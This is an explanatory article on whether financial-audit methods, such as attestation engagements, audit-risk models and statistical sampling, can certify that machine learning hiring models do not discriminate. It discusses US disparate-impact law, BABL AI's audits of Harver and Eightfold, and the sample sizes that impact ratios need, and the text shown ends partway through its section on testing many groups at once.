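# Can Sampling Audits and Third-Party Attestation Certify That a Machine Learning Model Does Not Discriminate?

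## What a financial audit certifies and what non-discrimination means

In a bias audit, someone outside the company examines whether an automated decision system disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or other group. Such a system usually relies on a learned model, which is a function that a computer has fitted to past data and that turns an input, such as a job application, into a score or a decision. Employers use learned models to rank applicants, lenders to approve loans and insurers to set premiums. Some governments now require bias audits. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, requires them for automated hiring and promotion tools.

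Algorithm auditing takes its name and much of its method from accounting. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) modelled a procedure for auditing algorithms on the financial audit, and they have used it for audits under the New York law. They complain that legislators call for audits but say little about how to perform them. An accountant's signature has a fairly exact meaning, but "does not discriminate" has several, and a model can satisfy one of them while failing another.

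### How a financial auditor reaches an opinion

A financial audit checks claims made by a company's management. In drawing up the accounts, management asserts, for example, that the stock in the warehouse exists and was worth $4 million on December 31, that customers owe $2 million, and that no loan is missing from the list of debts. The auditor provides an attestation, which is a signed conclusion by an independent party on whether someone else's claim meets stated criteria. As Lam and colleagues note, the intended readers are investors, lenders and regulators, who need to know whether the company's figures are reliable before they make decisions.

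Criteria are the written conditions against which the auditor judges the claim. For accounts, these are the accounting standards, which specify, for example, whether a firm values its stock at cost or at what it would sell for. Without such a rule, the $4 million figure is neither right nor wrong. Lam and colleagues say that criteria should be verifiable or observable, so that an auditor can reach an unambiguous answer from the available evidence. They also cite ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on things other than accounts, which requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The statement "our model is fair" falls well short of these requirements.

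Then the auditor gathers evidence by counting boxes in the warehouse, writing to customers to ask what they owe, and following invoices through to the bank statement. Most companies have too many transactions to check them all, so the auditor usually draws a sample and uses it to reach a conclusion about the whole set of items, called the population. The audit ends with a standard statement that, in the auditor's opinion, the accounts present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting standards. An error is material if it is large enough to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. If management refuses to correct a material error, the auditor states an exception in the opinion or, if the error affects the accounts throughout, gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

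Auditors offer one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, the level given by an ordinary annual audit, is high but short of certainty. It requires enough evidence for the auditor to state a positive opinion that the accounts are free of material misstatement. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questions to management and checks that the figures are consistent. The auditor then concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. The difference in wording matters because an auditor who has examined very little can truthfully say that nothing came to light. Neither level is a guarantee, since even a careful auditor can miss a fraud in which a manager and a customer forge documents together.

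The auditor also decides whether to test the company's controls, its records, or both. A control is a procedure the company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second manager to approve each payment over $10,000. To test this control, the auditor samples those payments and looks for the second approval. To test the records, the auditor checks whether the goods for individual payments arrived and the amounts were right. A payment with both approvals can still be wrong. But if the control works, the auditor has some reason to trust payments outside the sample, because they went through the same procedure, and can check fewer payments individually.

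For a machine learning model, the developer's practice of testing each new version for group differences before release would be a control, and the decision on one applicant would be a record. An auditor who examined only the control could correctly certify that the developer always runs the test, even if the model rejected women at twice the rate of men.

### What "does not discriminate" could mean

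Disparate treatment is the sense closest to everyday speech: a decision that goes against someone because of the group they belong to. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal statute on discrimination at work, forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion on the statute, those words describe a but-for cause, meaning that the decision would have come out differently without it. For a model *f* that sees a group label and the rest of the application, *x*, the claim to certify would be:

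*f*(*x*, man) = *f*(*x*, woman), for every application *x*

An auditor can test this claim by switching the sex label and checking whether the output changes. A developer can easily satisfy it by deleting the label, but the application may still name a women's college or show a year's gap after a birth, and a model can use such details as stand-ins for sex. The formula doesn't specify whether the auditor should change those details too when "only" the sex changes, so the audit criteria must specify it. The claim also covers every application, so a single counterexample makes it false.

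Adverse impact, which lawyers more often call disparate impact, is a substantial difference in outcomes between groups under a rule that need not mention group membership. It entered US law in 1971 with the Supreme Court's decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The power company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test as a condition of employment. Neither requirement was significantly related to success in the job, and both disqualified black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones. The lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed the statute at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

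An auditor needs numbers for "substantial difference", and three are in common use. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the model selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

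- selection rates: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50 for men, 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 for women
- impact ratio for women: 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8
- demographic parity gap: 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted jointly in 1978. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and selecting one fewer woman would lower it to 0.78. The ratio and the gap can also give quite different impressions of the same model. If it selected only 5 men and 4 women, the ratio would still be 0.8 but the gap would shrink to 0.01.

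A threshold like this is hard to avoid. The Office of Legal Counsel, which argues against the doctrine, says that virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact on some protected group. If so, almost nobody could truthfully certify a difference of zero.

A ratio below the line does not establish a violation either. Under Title VII as amended in 1991, a case that reaches summary judgment or trial goes through three steps. The complainant must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, and it is not enough even there, because the complainant must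 also show that a particular practice causes the disparity.

In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery cited the high share of nonwhite staff in cannery jobs and the low share in other jobs as evidence of discrimination. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough and that they had to identify the specific practice responsible. Similarly, a ratio computed from final hires reflects the choices of recruiters and interviewers as well as a machine learning model's scores, so an auditor assessing the model has to measure outcomes at the step where it is used.

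The duties to avoid disparate treatment and adverse impact can also conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than the others, then threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would have lost such a suit. A developer who gives women a lower pass mark to raise an impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.8 is in a similar position, because the model now meets the four-fifths rule by basing decisions on sex. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and considers even a change that never mentions race to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, retuning a model after a poor bias audit could be unlawful even if the model never receives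 a group label.

Computer scientists have added a third sense, the equal treatment of similar individuals. Here the comparison runs between persons. If two applicants differ little in what matters for the job, their scores should differ little too. In symbols, for any two applicants *x* and *y*,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *d* measures how different the two are in relevant respects and *L* is a constant that limits how fast scores may change. Equal selection rates do nothing to secure this. A model that picked the 50 best men and 50 women at random would have an impact ratio of exactly 1, and would treat a great many individual women badly. The difficulty lies in *d*. Somebody has to decide whether five years in a small firm resembles three in a large one, and nothing comparable to the accounting standards exists to settle it. Until somebody writes *d* down, an auditor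 has no criterion to apply.

### Why a certificate must name its measure

Measures of fairness between groups can conflict even when everyone has acted honestly. Suppose we knew which of the same 200 applicants would do the job well, though this is rarely known in practice.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Capable applicants | 50 | 40 |
| Applicants the model selects | 50 | 40 |
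| Capable applicants the model selects | 40 | 32 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Capable share of those it selects | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of capable applicants it selects | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of the other applicants it selects | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The developer can correctly say that a capable woman is as likely to be selected as a capable man, and that the share of selected applicants who are capable is the same among men and women. A critic can correctly reply that women are selected at four-fifths of the men's rate, and might add that a man who can't do the job is more likely to be selected than a woman who can't.

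More careful engineering will not remove the disagreement. In either group, the share of applicants who are both capable and selected equals the selection rate times the share of selected applicants who are capable. It also equals the share of all applicants who are capable times the share of capable applicants who are selected. Both products are 0.50 × 0.80 for men and 0.40 × 0.80 for women. If the share of selected applicants who are capable and the share of capable applicants who are selected are each the same for both sexes, the women's selection rate must be 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 times the men's.

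The developer could equalise the selection rates by taking ten more women. Only eight capable women remain, so the best choice would be those eight and two who are not capable. All capable women would then be selected, compared with 80 percent of capable men. Deciding which of these inequalities is unfair is a moral and legal question. The auditor can measure all of them, but if the auditor certifies only that the model "does not discriminate", readers would have to guess which one the auditor meant.

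Selection rates are easier to measure than the other quantities in the table because they require only the decisions and the applicants' groups. The others depend on knowing who is capable. An employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed, and its ratings of the people it hired may be prejudiced.

### Where US federal law stands

The federal government now opposes disparate-impact liability, though the statute has not changed. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 (*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible" and orders agencies to deprioritize its enforcement. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines, including the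 Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, a disparity matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department announced that employers can therefore use aptitude tests or SAT scores without fear of violating Title VII simply because results differ between groups. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations, and the Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of its part of the guidelines for November 2026, effective January 2027. But the June opinion does not bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell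 points out, and it does not end private or state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states insist in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable.

An employer in New York or California may therefore want a certificate about adverse impact, which federal agencies no longer ask for, and perhaps another about disparate treatment. For either one, an auditor would usually examine a sample of decisions and sign an opinion. Which of the two claims can an auditor support this way?

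## How the audit engagement was adapted to algorithms

Under the most detailed method published so far, the auditor signs a statement about the company's own bias testing instead of either claim. The testing is easier to check than the model, but a statement about it gives the reader different information.

In what Lam and colleagues call a criterion audit, an independent outsider determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a framework, usually a law. Someone first has to turn the framework into a list of conditions, and the system passes only if it satisfies them all. All six authors worked for BABL AI, an auditing firm in Iowa City, and they acknowledge that the firm has a business interest in audits becoming common.

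### From questionnaire to certificate

The audit starts with scoping. Through a questionnaire or interviews with staff, the auditor learns what the system does and whether anyone has tested it for bias. Before scoping, BABL AI asks prospective clients whether they have tested their tools enough to qualify and guides those that need more preparation, according to its *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*. A company with no test results would therefore get advice instead of a failing report.

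The company then submits documents for each criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for anything missing, and forms an initial opinion, assuming the documents are true. In the third step, the auditor checks that assumption. The auditor might do this by reading the company's internal messages, or by watching an employee rerun the bias calculation and comparing the result with the submitted figures.

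Next, the auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may see the draft first and point out factual errors. Finally, the auditor issues a certificate stating whether the system passed or failed. BABL AI also has a middle grade, "Minor Remediations".

### What the criteria ask for

Lam and colleagues wrote fourteen criteria for the New York law. Eight concern the disparate impact analysis. The company must define the tool, the dataset, the demographic categories and what counts as a favourable outcome. It must also define the rate it measures, identify the group with the highest rate, disclose the impact ratios of the other groups, and calculate whether the differences are statistically significant. Three criteria concern governance. A person or committee must be accountable for disparate-impact risks, have defined duties,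 and have been carrying out those duties before the audit. The last three require a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates risks of bias.

The law requires only a disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other two groups because they doubt that an auditor can trust the analysis without knowing who was responsible for it and what they were looking for. Suppose a hiring tool displays candidates page by page and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. A good risk assessment would mention this, and the auditor could then ask whether the company accounted for it when calculating its impact ratios.

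ForHumanity, a non-profit that certified BABL AI's lead auditors, takes a similar approach in its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023). It wants criteria that an auditor can mark "compliant" or "non-compliant", and describes its project as a move from financial audits to "process audits".

None of the fourteen criteria sets a maximum difference between groups. If an impact ratio is below 0.8, the company has to justify it, but the system can still pass.

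*Summary of Bias Audit Results* (BABL AI, 2025) covers an audit of the Harver Platform, which scores job candidates on personality, cognitive ability and job skills. Under a revised version of the criterion, the company must calculate rates and impact ratios for each sex, each race and each combination, and explain what may have contributed to any ratio below 0.8. Harver submitted results from its own tests on data from April and May 2025. Six of the eight men of two or more races had received a recommendation, compared with all eight Asian men, so the impact ratio for men of two or more races was 0.75. Harver therefore owed a justification, which BABL AI defines as a compelling reason with "normative force", more than an explanation. BABL AI passed Harver on the criterion. The published summary gives the ratio but not the justification, so readers can't judge it.

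The auditor's decision is easy to defend because the group had only eight people, and one more recommendation would have raised the ratio to 0.875. But under the same criterion, the auditor could also have passed a ratio of 0.75 in a group of 8,000 if the reason seemed good enough.

The auditor had to make a similar judgement about the cut-off. Harver counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above the 46th percentile. About 54 percent of the people used to set such a cut-off should pass it. In the audit data, about 88 percent of the 282 candidates whose sex was known passed, which suggests that they scored well above that group. The criteria required Harver to justify both the cut-off and the dataset, and BABL AI accepted both. Harver's customers can choose other cut-offs, for which the published ratios may not hold.

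### Who runs the tests

Harver tested its own model, and BABL AI checked the testing. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification. In a direct assessment, the auditor would get access to the model and test it. The distinction comes loosely from accounting. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) calls it an attestation engagement when someone else measures the subject against the criteria and the auditor checks the result, and a direct engagement when the auditor does the measuring. (The IAASB is the international board that writes auditing standards.)

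Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification partly because it costs less. Some companies use hundreds of algorithms, and an auditor can review a file of test results much faster than they can build a test for each system. BABL AI adds that the auditor doesn't need to connect to the client's technical systems and takes on less liability. Lam and colleagues' other main reason is independence, since auditors who design and run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge whether those tests were any good.

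The cost argument is persuasive, but the one about independence is weaker. Nobody thinks a financial auditor loses independence by counting boxes in a warehouse to test management's figure. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor makes the first measurement, but the auditor can still make another, and the IAASB lists recalculation and re-performance among the auditor's ordinary techniques. An auditor could take Harver's table as the claim and test its ratios by running the model on a new set of applications. The procedures BABL AI lists in its reports include reading documents, interviewing staff, observing some of the company's analysis and inspecting samples of the test data, but not running the model.

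An auditor who watches the calculation being repeated can catch wrong formulas, missing groups and figures that don't match the data, so critics who object that indirect verification certifies paperwork go a little too far. But if someone deleted the rejected women from the file beforehand, a correct calculation would lead to a false conclusion. Lam and colleagues concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, and BABL AI admits that a company can still lie, hide problems or alter its test results without the auditor noticing.

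Even an honest company may have only weak evidence to submit. Eightfold AI sells an automated interviewer that uses one large language model (a system that generates text) to question job candidates and another to score the transcripts. Eightfold had data on the sex of 1,645 real candidates but too little on race. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), Eightfold therefore had a language model play the candidates for the race test, using twelve personas such as "anxious" and "evasive", and indicated race only through the candidate's name. The impact ratios for race ranged from 0.963 to 1.

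Such a test can show whether the system reacts to a name, which is evidence about disparate treatment. It shows much less about adverse impact, because real applicants of different races may also differ in schooling, work history and how well speech recognition software understands them. The auditor drew attention to the artificial data and warned that real interviews might differ, but added that this did not modify the opinion. The opinion has the same wording as Harver's and as one in BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024). All three describe the company's bias testing and results as "prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria outlined below", which doesn't indicate whether the candidates were real.

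### How much checking is enough

Financial auditors plan their work around audit risk, the chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* gives the usual formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would be materially wrong if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to catch such an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it too.

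Suppose that a company's stock is hard to value, so the auditor puts the inherent risk at 0.80. The controls are mediocre, with a control risk of 0.50, and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 0.05. Then:

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125

The auditor's tests must catch at least seven out of eight of the errors that get past the company. If the auditor decides not to rely on the controls, control risk rises to 1, detection risk has to fall to 0.0625, and the tests must catch fifteen out of sixteen. *AS 1101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, likewise requires a lower detection risk, and therefore more evidence, when the risk of a misstatement is higher. Auditors can't simply assume that control risk is low, because *Auditing Standard No. 8*, an earlier version of the standard, requires them to test a company's controls if they want to rely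 on them.

The decimals are illustrative, since the IAASB considers these risks a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. Financial auditors can base that judgement on long experience of which accounts tend to be misstated, but it is unclear whether anyone can judge inherent and control risk for a learned model.

How easily an auditor can estimate inherent risk depends on the claim. "We calculated our impact ratios correctly" is much like an accounting claim, and an experienced auditor will know the usual mistakes. "No group's impact ratio is below 0.8 when employers use our model" is harder, because the auditor would need to know how often comparable models fail before anyone corrects them, and developers have little reason to publish their failures. It is also unclear which models are comparable, since one that ranks nurses may behave quite differently from one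 that ranks drivers. The inherent risk would be close to 1 for a claim of no group difference at all, because almost nobody could truthfully make it.

Control risk is easier to investigate. An auditor could give the developer's release test 20 models with a known bias against women and count how many pass. If four did, the control risk would be roughly 0.2, though only for biases like those the auditor planted. A test that catches a crude penalty for women's colleges might still miss a bias against older women. Control risk is less useful for the governance criteria, where the auditor is auditing the control itself. The IAASB makes a similar point about engagements on the effectiveness of controls.

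Indirect verification is also a problem because the company and the auditor may rely on the same data. The formula works only if detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses an error the company has already missed. Suppose that, in the stock example, half of the errors the company missed came from a faulty file that the auditor also relied on. The auditor would miss all of these and an eighth of the rest, for a detection risk of 0.5625. The audit risk would then be 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.5625 = 0.225, more than four times what the auditor had planned to accept.

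An auditor who can't estimate inherent or control risk can set both to 1. Detection risk must then be 0.05 to achieve an audit risk of 0.05, and all the assurance must come from the auditor's own tests. This is a good reason to choose direct assessment when the claim concerns the model's behaviour.

### What accountants sign

Accountants have entered the field mostly with their existing forms of report. ISAE 3000 is broad enough to cover a company's controls, its compliance with a law or its non-financial performance. The IAASB gives "ABC's internal control operated effectively in terms of XYZ criteria" as an example of a statement an auditor might examine. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the auditor can examine that aspect alone, but may have to make clear that the report doesn't cover the rest. For example, an auditor could report on the impact ratios for sex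 and race while making no claim about disability.

Another template is the System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, which American accountants write about firms that provide services such as payroll or data storage. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 and SOC 3 cover matters such as security, availability and privacy, and SOC 3 is the version for general readers. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* describes SOC 2 as an examination of a firm's system description and controls. None of these reports involves comparing how a model treats men and women. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy*, a sales page by an accounting firm, acknowledges that SOC reports were not designed to validate a model's accuracy or address bias.

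Sensiba instead offers agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings. A client might ask the accountant to recompute 20 impact ratios, and the report would state how many matched. The IAASB doesn't count this as assurance, because the accountant draws no overall conclusion, and it warns against using the word "audit" in a way that implies assurance. Such a report could still be quite useful for a bias audit, because readers can see exactly what the accountant did.

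In November 2025, Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* described a still-forming market. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, expected examinations of how a system functions to be more common at developers, and examinations of governance to be more common at businesses that use the systems. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware said her company calls its product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in some places. She also described a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor first considers its own risks and what it wants to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. In a bias audit, this could let the vendor leave out the group that its model treats worst, though it may be sensible for a general product review.

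Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* reports that the AICPA's standards board has proposed updates for sustainability and other emerging subjects, with comments due by June 30, 2026. CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, says in Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI* that many firms do not yet offer AI assurance.

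Companies can also seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems (the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI). A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors, points out that neither standard covers assurance of an individual AI system.

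The article uses a fictional lender, SmartLoan, to show what an auditor could do instead. The auditor checks whether SmartLoan has formal fairness policies and has documented its steps against bias, then compares approval rates between demographic groups in a sample of data. In the article's account, reviews of documents and controls support limited assurance, and direct tests of outcomes support reasonable assurance. BABL AI offers reasonable assurance although it relies heavily on documents and interviews. This is compatible with ISAE 3000, which defines the two levels by the remaining risk of a wrong conclusion, not by technique. But BABL AI's assurance covers the audited company's statements about its testing, and the same evidence would support a claim about how the model treats people much less strongly.

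In shortened or typical wording, the statements that auditors can sign are:

| Engagement | Signed statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion audit | In our opinion, the company's bias testing and results meet the listed criteria in all material respects. | Process and calculation |
| ISAE 3000, on controls | In our opinion, the company's bias controls operated effectively from January to June. | Process |
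| SOC 2-style report | In our opinion, the company described its system fairly, and its controls worked throughout the period. | Process |
| Agreed-upon procedures | We recomputed the 20 impact ratios from the company's file, and all of them matched. | Calculation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. | Process |
| Evaluation of how a system functions | In our opinion, the system met the agreed performance measures in our tests. | Outcomes, if the measures include them |
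| ISAE 3000, on outcomes | In our opinion, the impact ratio for women was at least 0.8 among applications scored from January to June. | Outcomes |

Applicants and employers mostly care about outcomes, and they can easily mistake the other statements for claims about outcomes. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) announces "We passed" after BABL AI audited another Eightfold product, a model that scores how well candidates match a job. The page also states that no audit can certify a model as "bias-free". None of the published ratios is below 0.88, which is reassuring. But the pass did not depend on the ratios alone, since the model could have passed with a ratio of 0.75, as Harver's did.

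The last statement in the table is closest to what readers probably think "passed" means. To sign it, an auditor needs evidence about everyone the model scored in those six months, but will usually have only a sample.

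## What a sample can establish about group differences

Accountants developed their sampling rules mainly to check that something rarely goes wrong, and for that purpose a few dozen records can be enough. An impact ratio compares two rates, so an auditor needs far more records to support a claim about it, and may fail to support the claim even when it is true.

### How accountants sample

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* covers audit sampling in the United States. The international standard, whose Irish edition is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), defines sampling units as the individual items in the population, such as invoices. The tolerable rate of deviation is the highest rate of departures from a control that the auditor will accept. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a different conclusion from the sample than from examining every item in the same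 way.

Sampling risk can lead a financial auditor to make two kinds of mistake. Rejecting a correct balance mostly wastes time, because the auditor will do more work and usually discover that the balance was correct. Accepting a materially wrong balance is worse, because investors may then rely on a false opinion. The PCAOB gives 5 percent as an example of a risk of incorrect acceptance that an auditor might have in mind. In a bias audit, incorrect acceptance means certifying a model that fails the criterion.

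Both standards let auditors choose items at random or by judgement. Only random selection allows the auditor to calculate the sampling risk.

For a hiring model, the population might be everyone who applied from January to June. The sampling unit should usually be the applicant, because ten applications from one person contain much the same information, and an auditor learns less from them than from applications by ten people. The list of applicants also has to be complete. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and suggests, for example, using shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales. To find rejected women whom someone had deleted from the applicant file, the auditor would likewise need another source, such as the confirmation emails sent to applicants.

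### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a company requires a second approval for large payments. The auditor draws *n* payments at random and finds the approval on every one. If a share *p* of all payments lacked it, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out any *p* for which that chance is 5 percent or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

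To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the deviation rate is below *p*, an auditor needs a sample of *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) items, rounded up, with no deviations. That is 59 items for *p* = 0.05 and 299 for *p* = 0.01. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, an auditor who finds no deviations in *n* items can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

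The PCAOB gives almost the same example, in which 60 items without a deviation support a tolerable rate of 5 percent. It adds that two deviations may be too many, which makes sense because 60 items would contain two or fewer about 42 percent of the time if the true rate were 5 percent. Population size doesn't appear in the formula, and the PCAOB says it has virtually no effect unless the population is very small. An auditor can therefore use a sample of 59 payments whether there are 10,000 payments or a million.

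The same rule works for a narrow test of disparate treatment. The auditor takes 299 random applications, switches the sex label on each, and counts every changed decision as an exception. If there are none, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the label alone changes fewer than 1 percent of decisions in that population. This is good evidence from an easy test, but among 100,000 applicants, the label could still change the outcome for almost 1,000.

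To measure adverse impact, an auditor has to estimate the selection rate for each group and compare the two, and both estimates contain sampling error. The auditor can't count exceptions in individual records, because one woman's rejection doesn't show whether the model selects women less often than men.

### The margin around an impact ratio

Suppose an auditor samples *n*₁ men and *n*₂ women and observes selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. If men have the higher rate, the impact ratio for women is *R* = *p*₂ ÷ *p*₁. Errors in *R* are lopsided because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. Errors in log *R* are closer to symmetrical because log *R* is a difference, log *p*₂ − log *p*₁.

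An observed rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A small error in *p* changes log *p* by that error divided by *p*, so the variance of log *p* is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* divided by *p*², or (1 − *p*)/(*np*). The variances of two independent samples add up, which gives the standard error:

SE = √[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂)]

A 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from *R* × e^(−1.96 × SE) to *R* × e^(1.96 × SE).

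If an auditor samples 100 men and 100 women and the model selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. The standard error of the log ratio is 0.158, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.09. The model might therefore select women at about three-fifths of the men's rate, or it might slightly favour them.

To certify that the ratio exceeds 0.8, the auditor needs only the lower limit and can replace 1.96 with 1.645, the value for one-sided 95 percent confidence. Suppose that the true selection rates are 50 percent for men and 45 percent for women. The true ratio is 0.9, so the claim is correct. On the log scale, the distance from 0.9 to 0.8 is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) = 0.1178. With *n* people in each group, SE is √(2.222/*n*). The auditor has an even chance of success when 1.645 × SE equals 0.1178:

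*n* = 2.222 × (1.645 ÷ 0.1178)² ≈ 430

For an 80 percent chance, the distance must also leave room for bad luck in the sample, which adds 0.842 to the 1.645:

*n* = 2.222 × (2.487 ÷ 0.1178)² ≈ 990

Even with 990 people in each group, the observed ratio has to reach about 0.865 before the auditor can sign. With 430, an honest company whose model meets the standard would be refused the certificate half the time. The numbers change quickly with the true rates:

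| True selection rates | True ratio | People per group for an even chance | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 110 | 250 |
| 50% and 47.5% | 0.95 | 190 | 440 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 430 | 990 |
| 50% and 42.5% | 0.85 | 1,730 | 3,960 |
| 5% and 4.5% | 0.90 | 7,840 | 17,900 |

The last row is a problem for employers who receive many applications for each job. The ratio depends on how many people the model selects, and when it selects only 5 percent, even a large sample contains few selected people.

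Testing for differences in a small group takes even more applicants. If a group makes up 4 percent of applicants, an employer needs about 25,000 applicants to have 990 members of it. That total is somewhat too high, because the comparison group would be much larger and its rate more precise. If the comparison group made up 60 percent of applicants, about 575 members of the small group would be enough, but the employer would still need more than 14,000 applicants.

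An auditor who knows which group each applicant belongs to can read far fewer files by sampling each group separately. Accountants call this stratification, and under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), auditors can apply the results from one stratum only to that stratum. The size of a group still limits its sample. If only 200 of an employer's 5,000 applicants belong to a group, the auditor can sample at most 200 people from it.

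### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The usual US test for adverse impact starts from the opposite assumption. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe it, a ratio below 0.8 counts only if the difference is also statistically significant. They measure significance with

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p̂* is the selection rate of both groups together. If *z* is at least 1.96, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance at most about 5 percent of the time under equal rates.

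If a model selects 10 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the women's selection rate is only 0.6 times the men's, but *z* is 1.29 and a significance test shows no adverse impact. With ten times as many decisions and the same selection rates, *z* is 4.08 and the test shows adverse impact. The test is a reasonable way to decide whether to accuse an employer, since a handful of decisions shouldn't be enough, but it is a bad way to decide whether to certify a model because a company could improve its chances by supplying less data.

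The interval for the ratio is also unreliable in very small groups. In the Harver audit, all eight Asian men were recommended, so the formula gives their rate a variance of zero, as if the auditor knew that the model recommends every Asian man. But by the zero-exception rule, this result is compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) therefore proposes a test that adapts to group size. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which summarises that work, criticises audits that compare a single estimate with an arbitrary threshold and ignore sampling error.

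### Many groups at once

Two sexes and seven racial categories make 14 combined groups. Suppose an auditor runs one test for each group, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, a model that treats every group alike has a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of failing at least one. Real tests are not quite independent, because they often share a comparison group, but the problem is much the same.

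Impact ratios have a further bias, because the auditor divides each group's selection rate by whichever observed rate happens to be highest. Suppose a model selects half of every group in the long run, and the auditor samples 50 people from each of 14 groups. By chance alone, the highest observed rate will typically be around 62 percent and the lowest around 38 percent. The worst impact ratio will then be about 0.6, even though the true ratio is 1.

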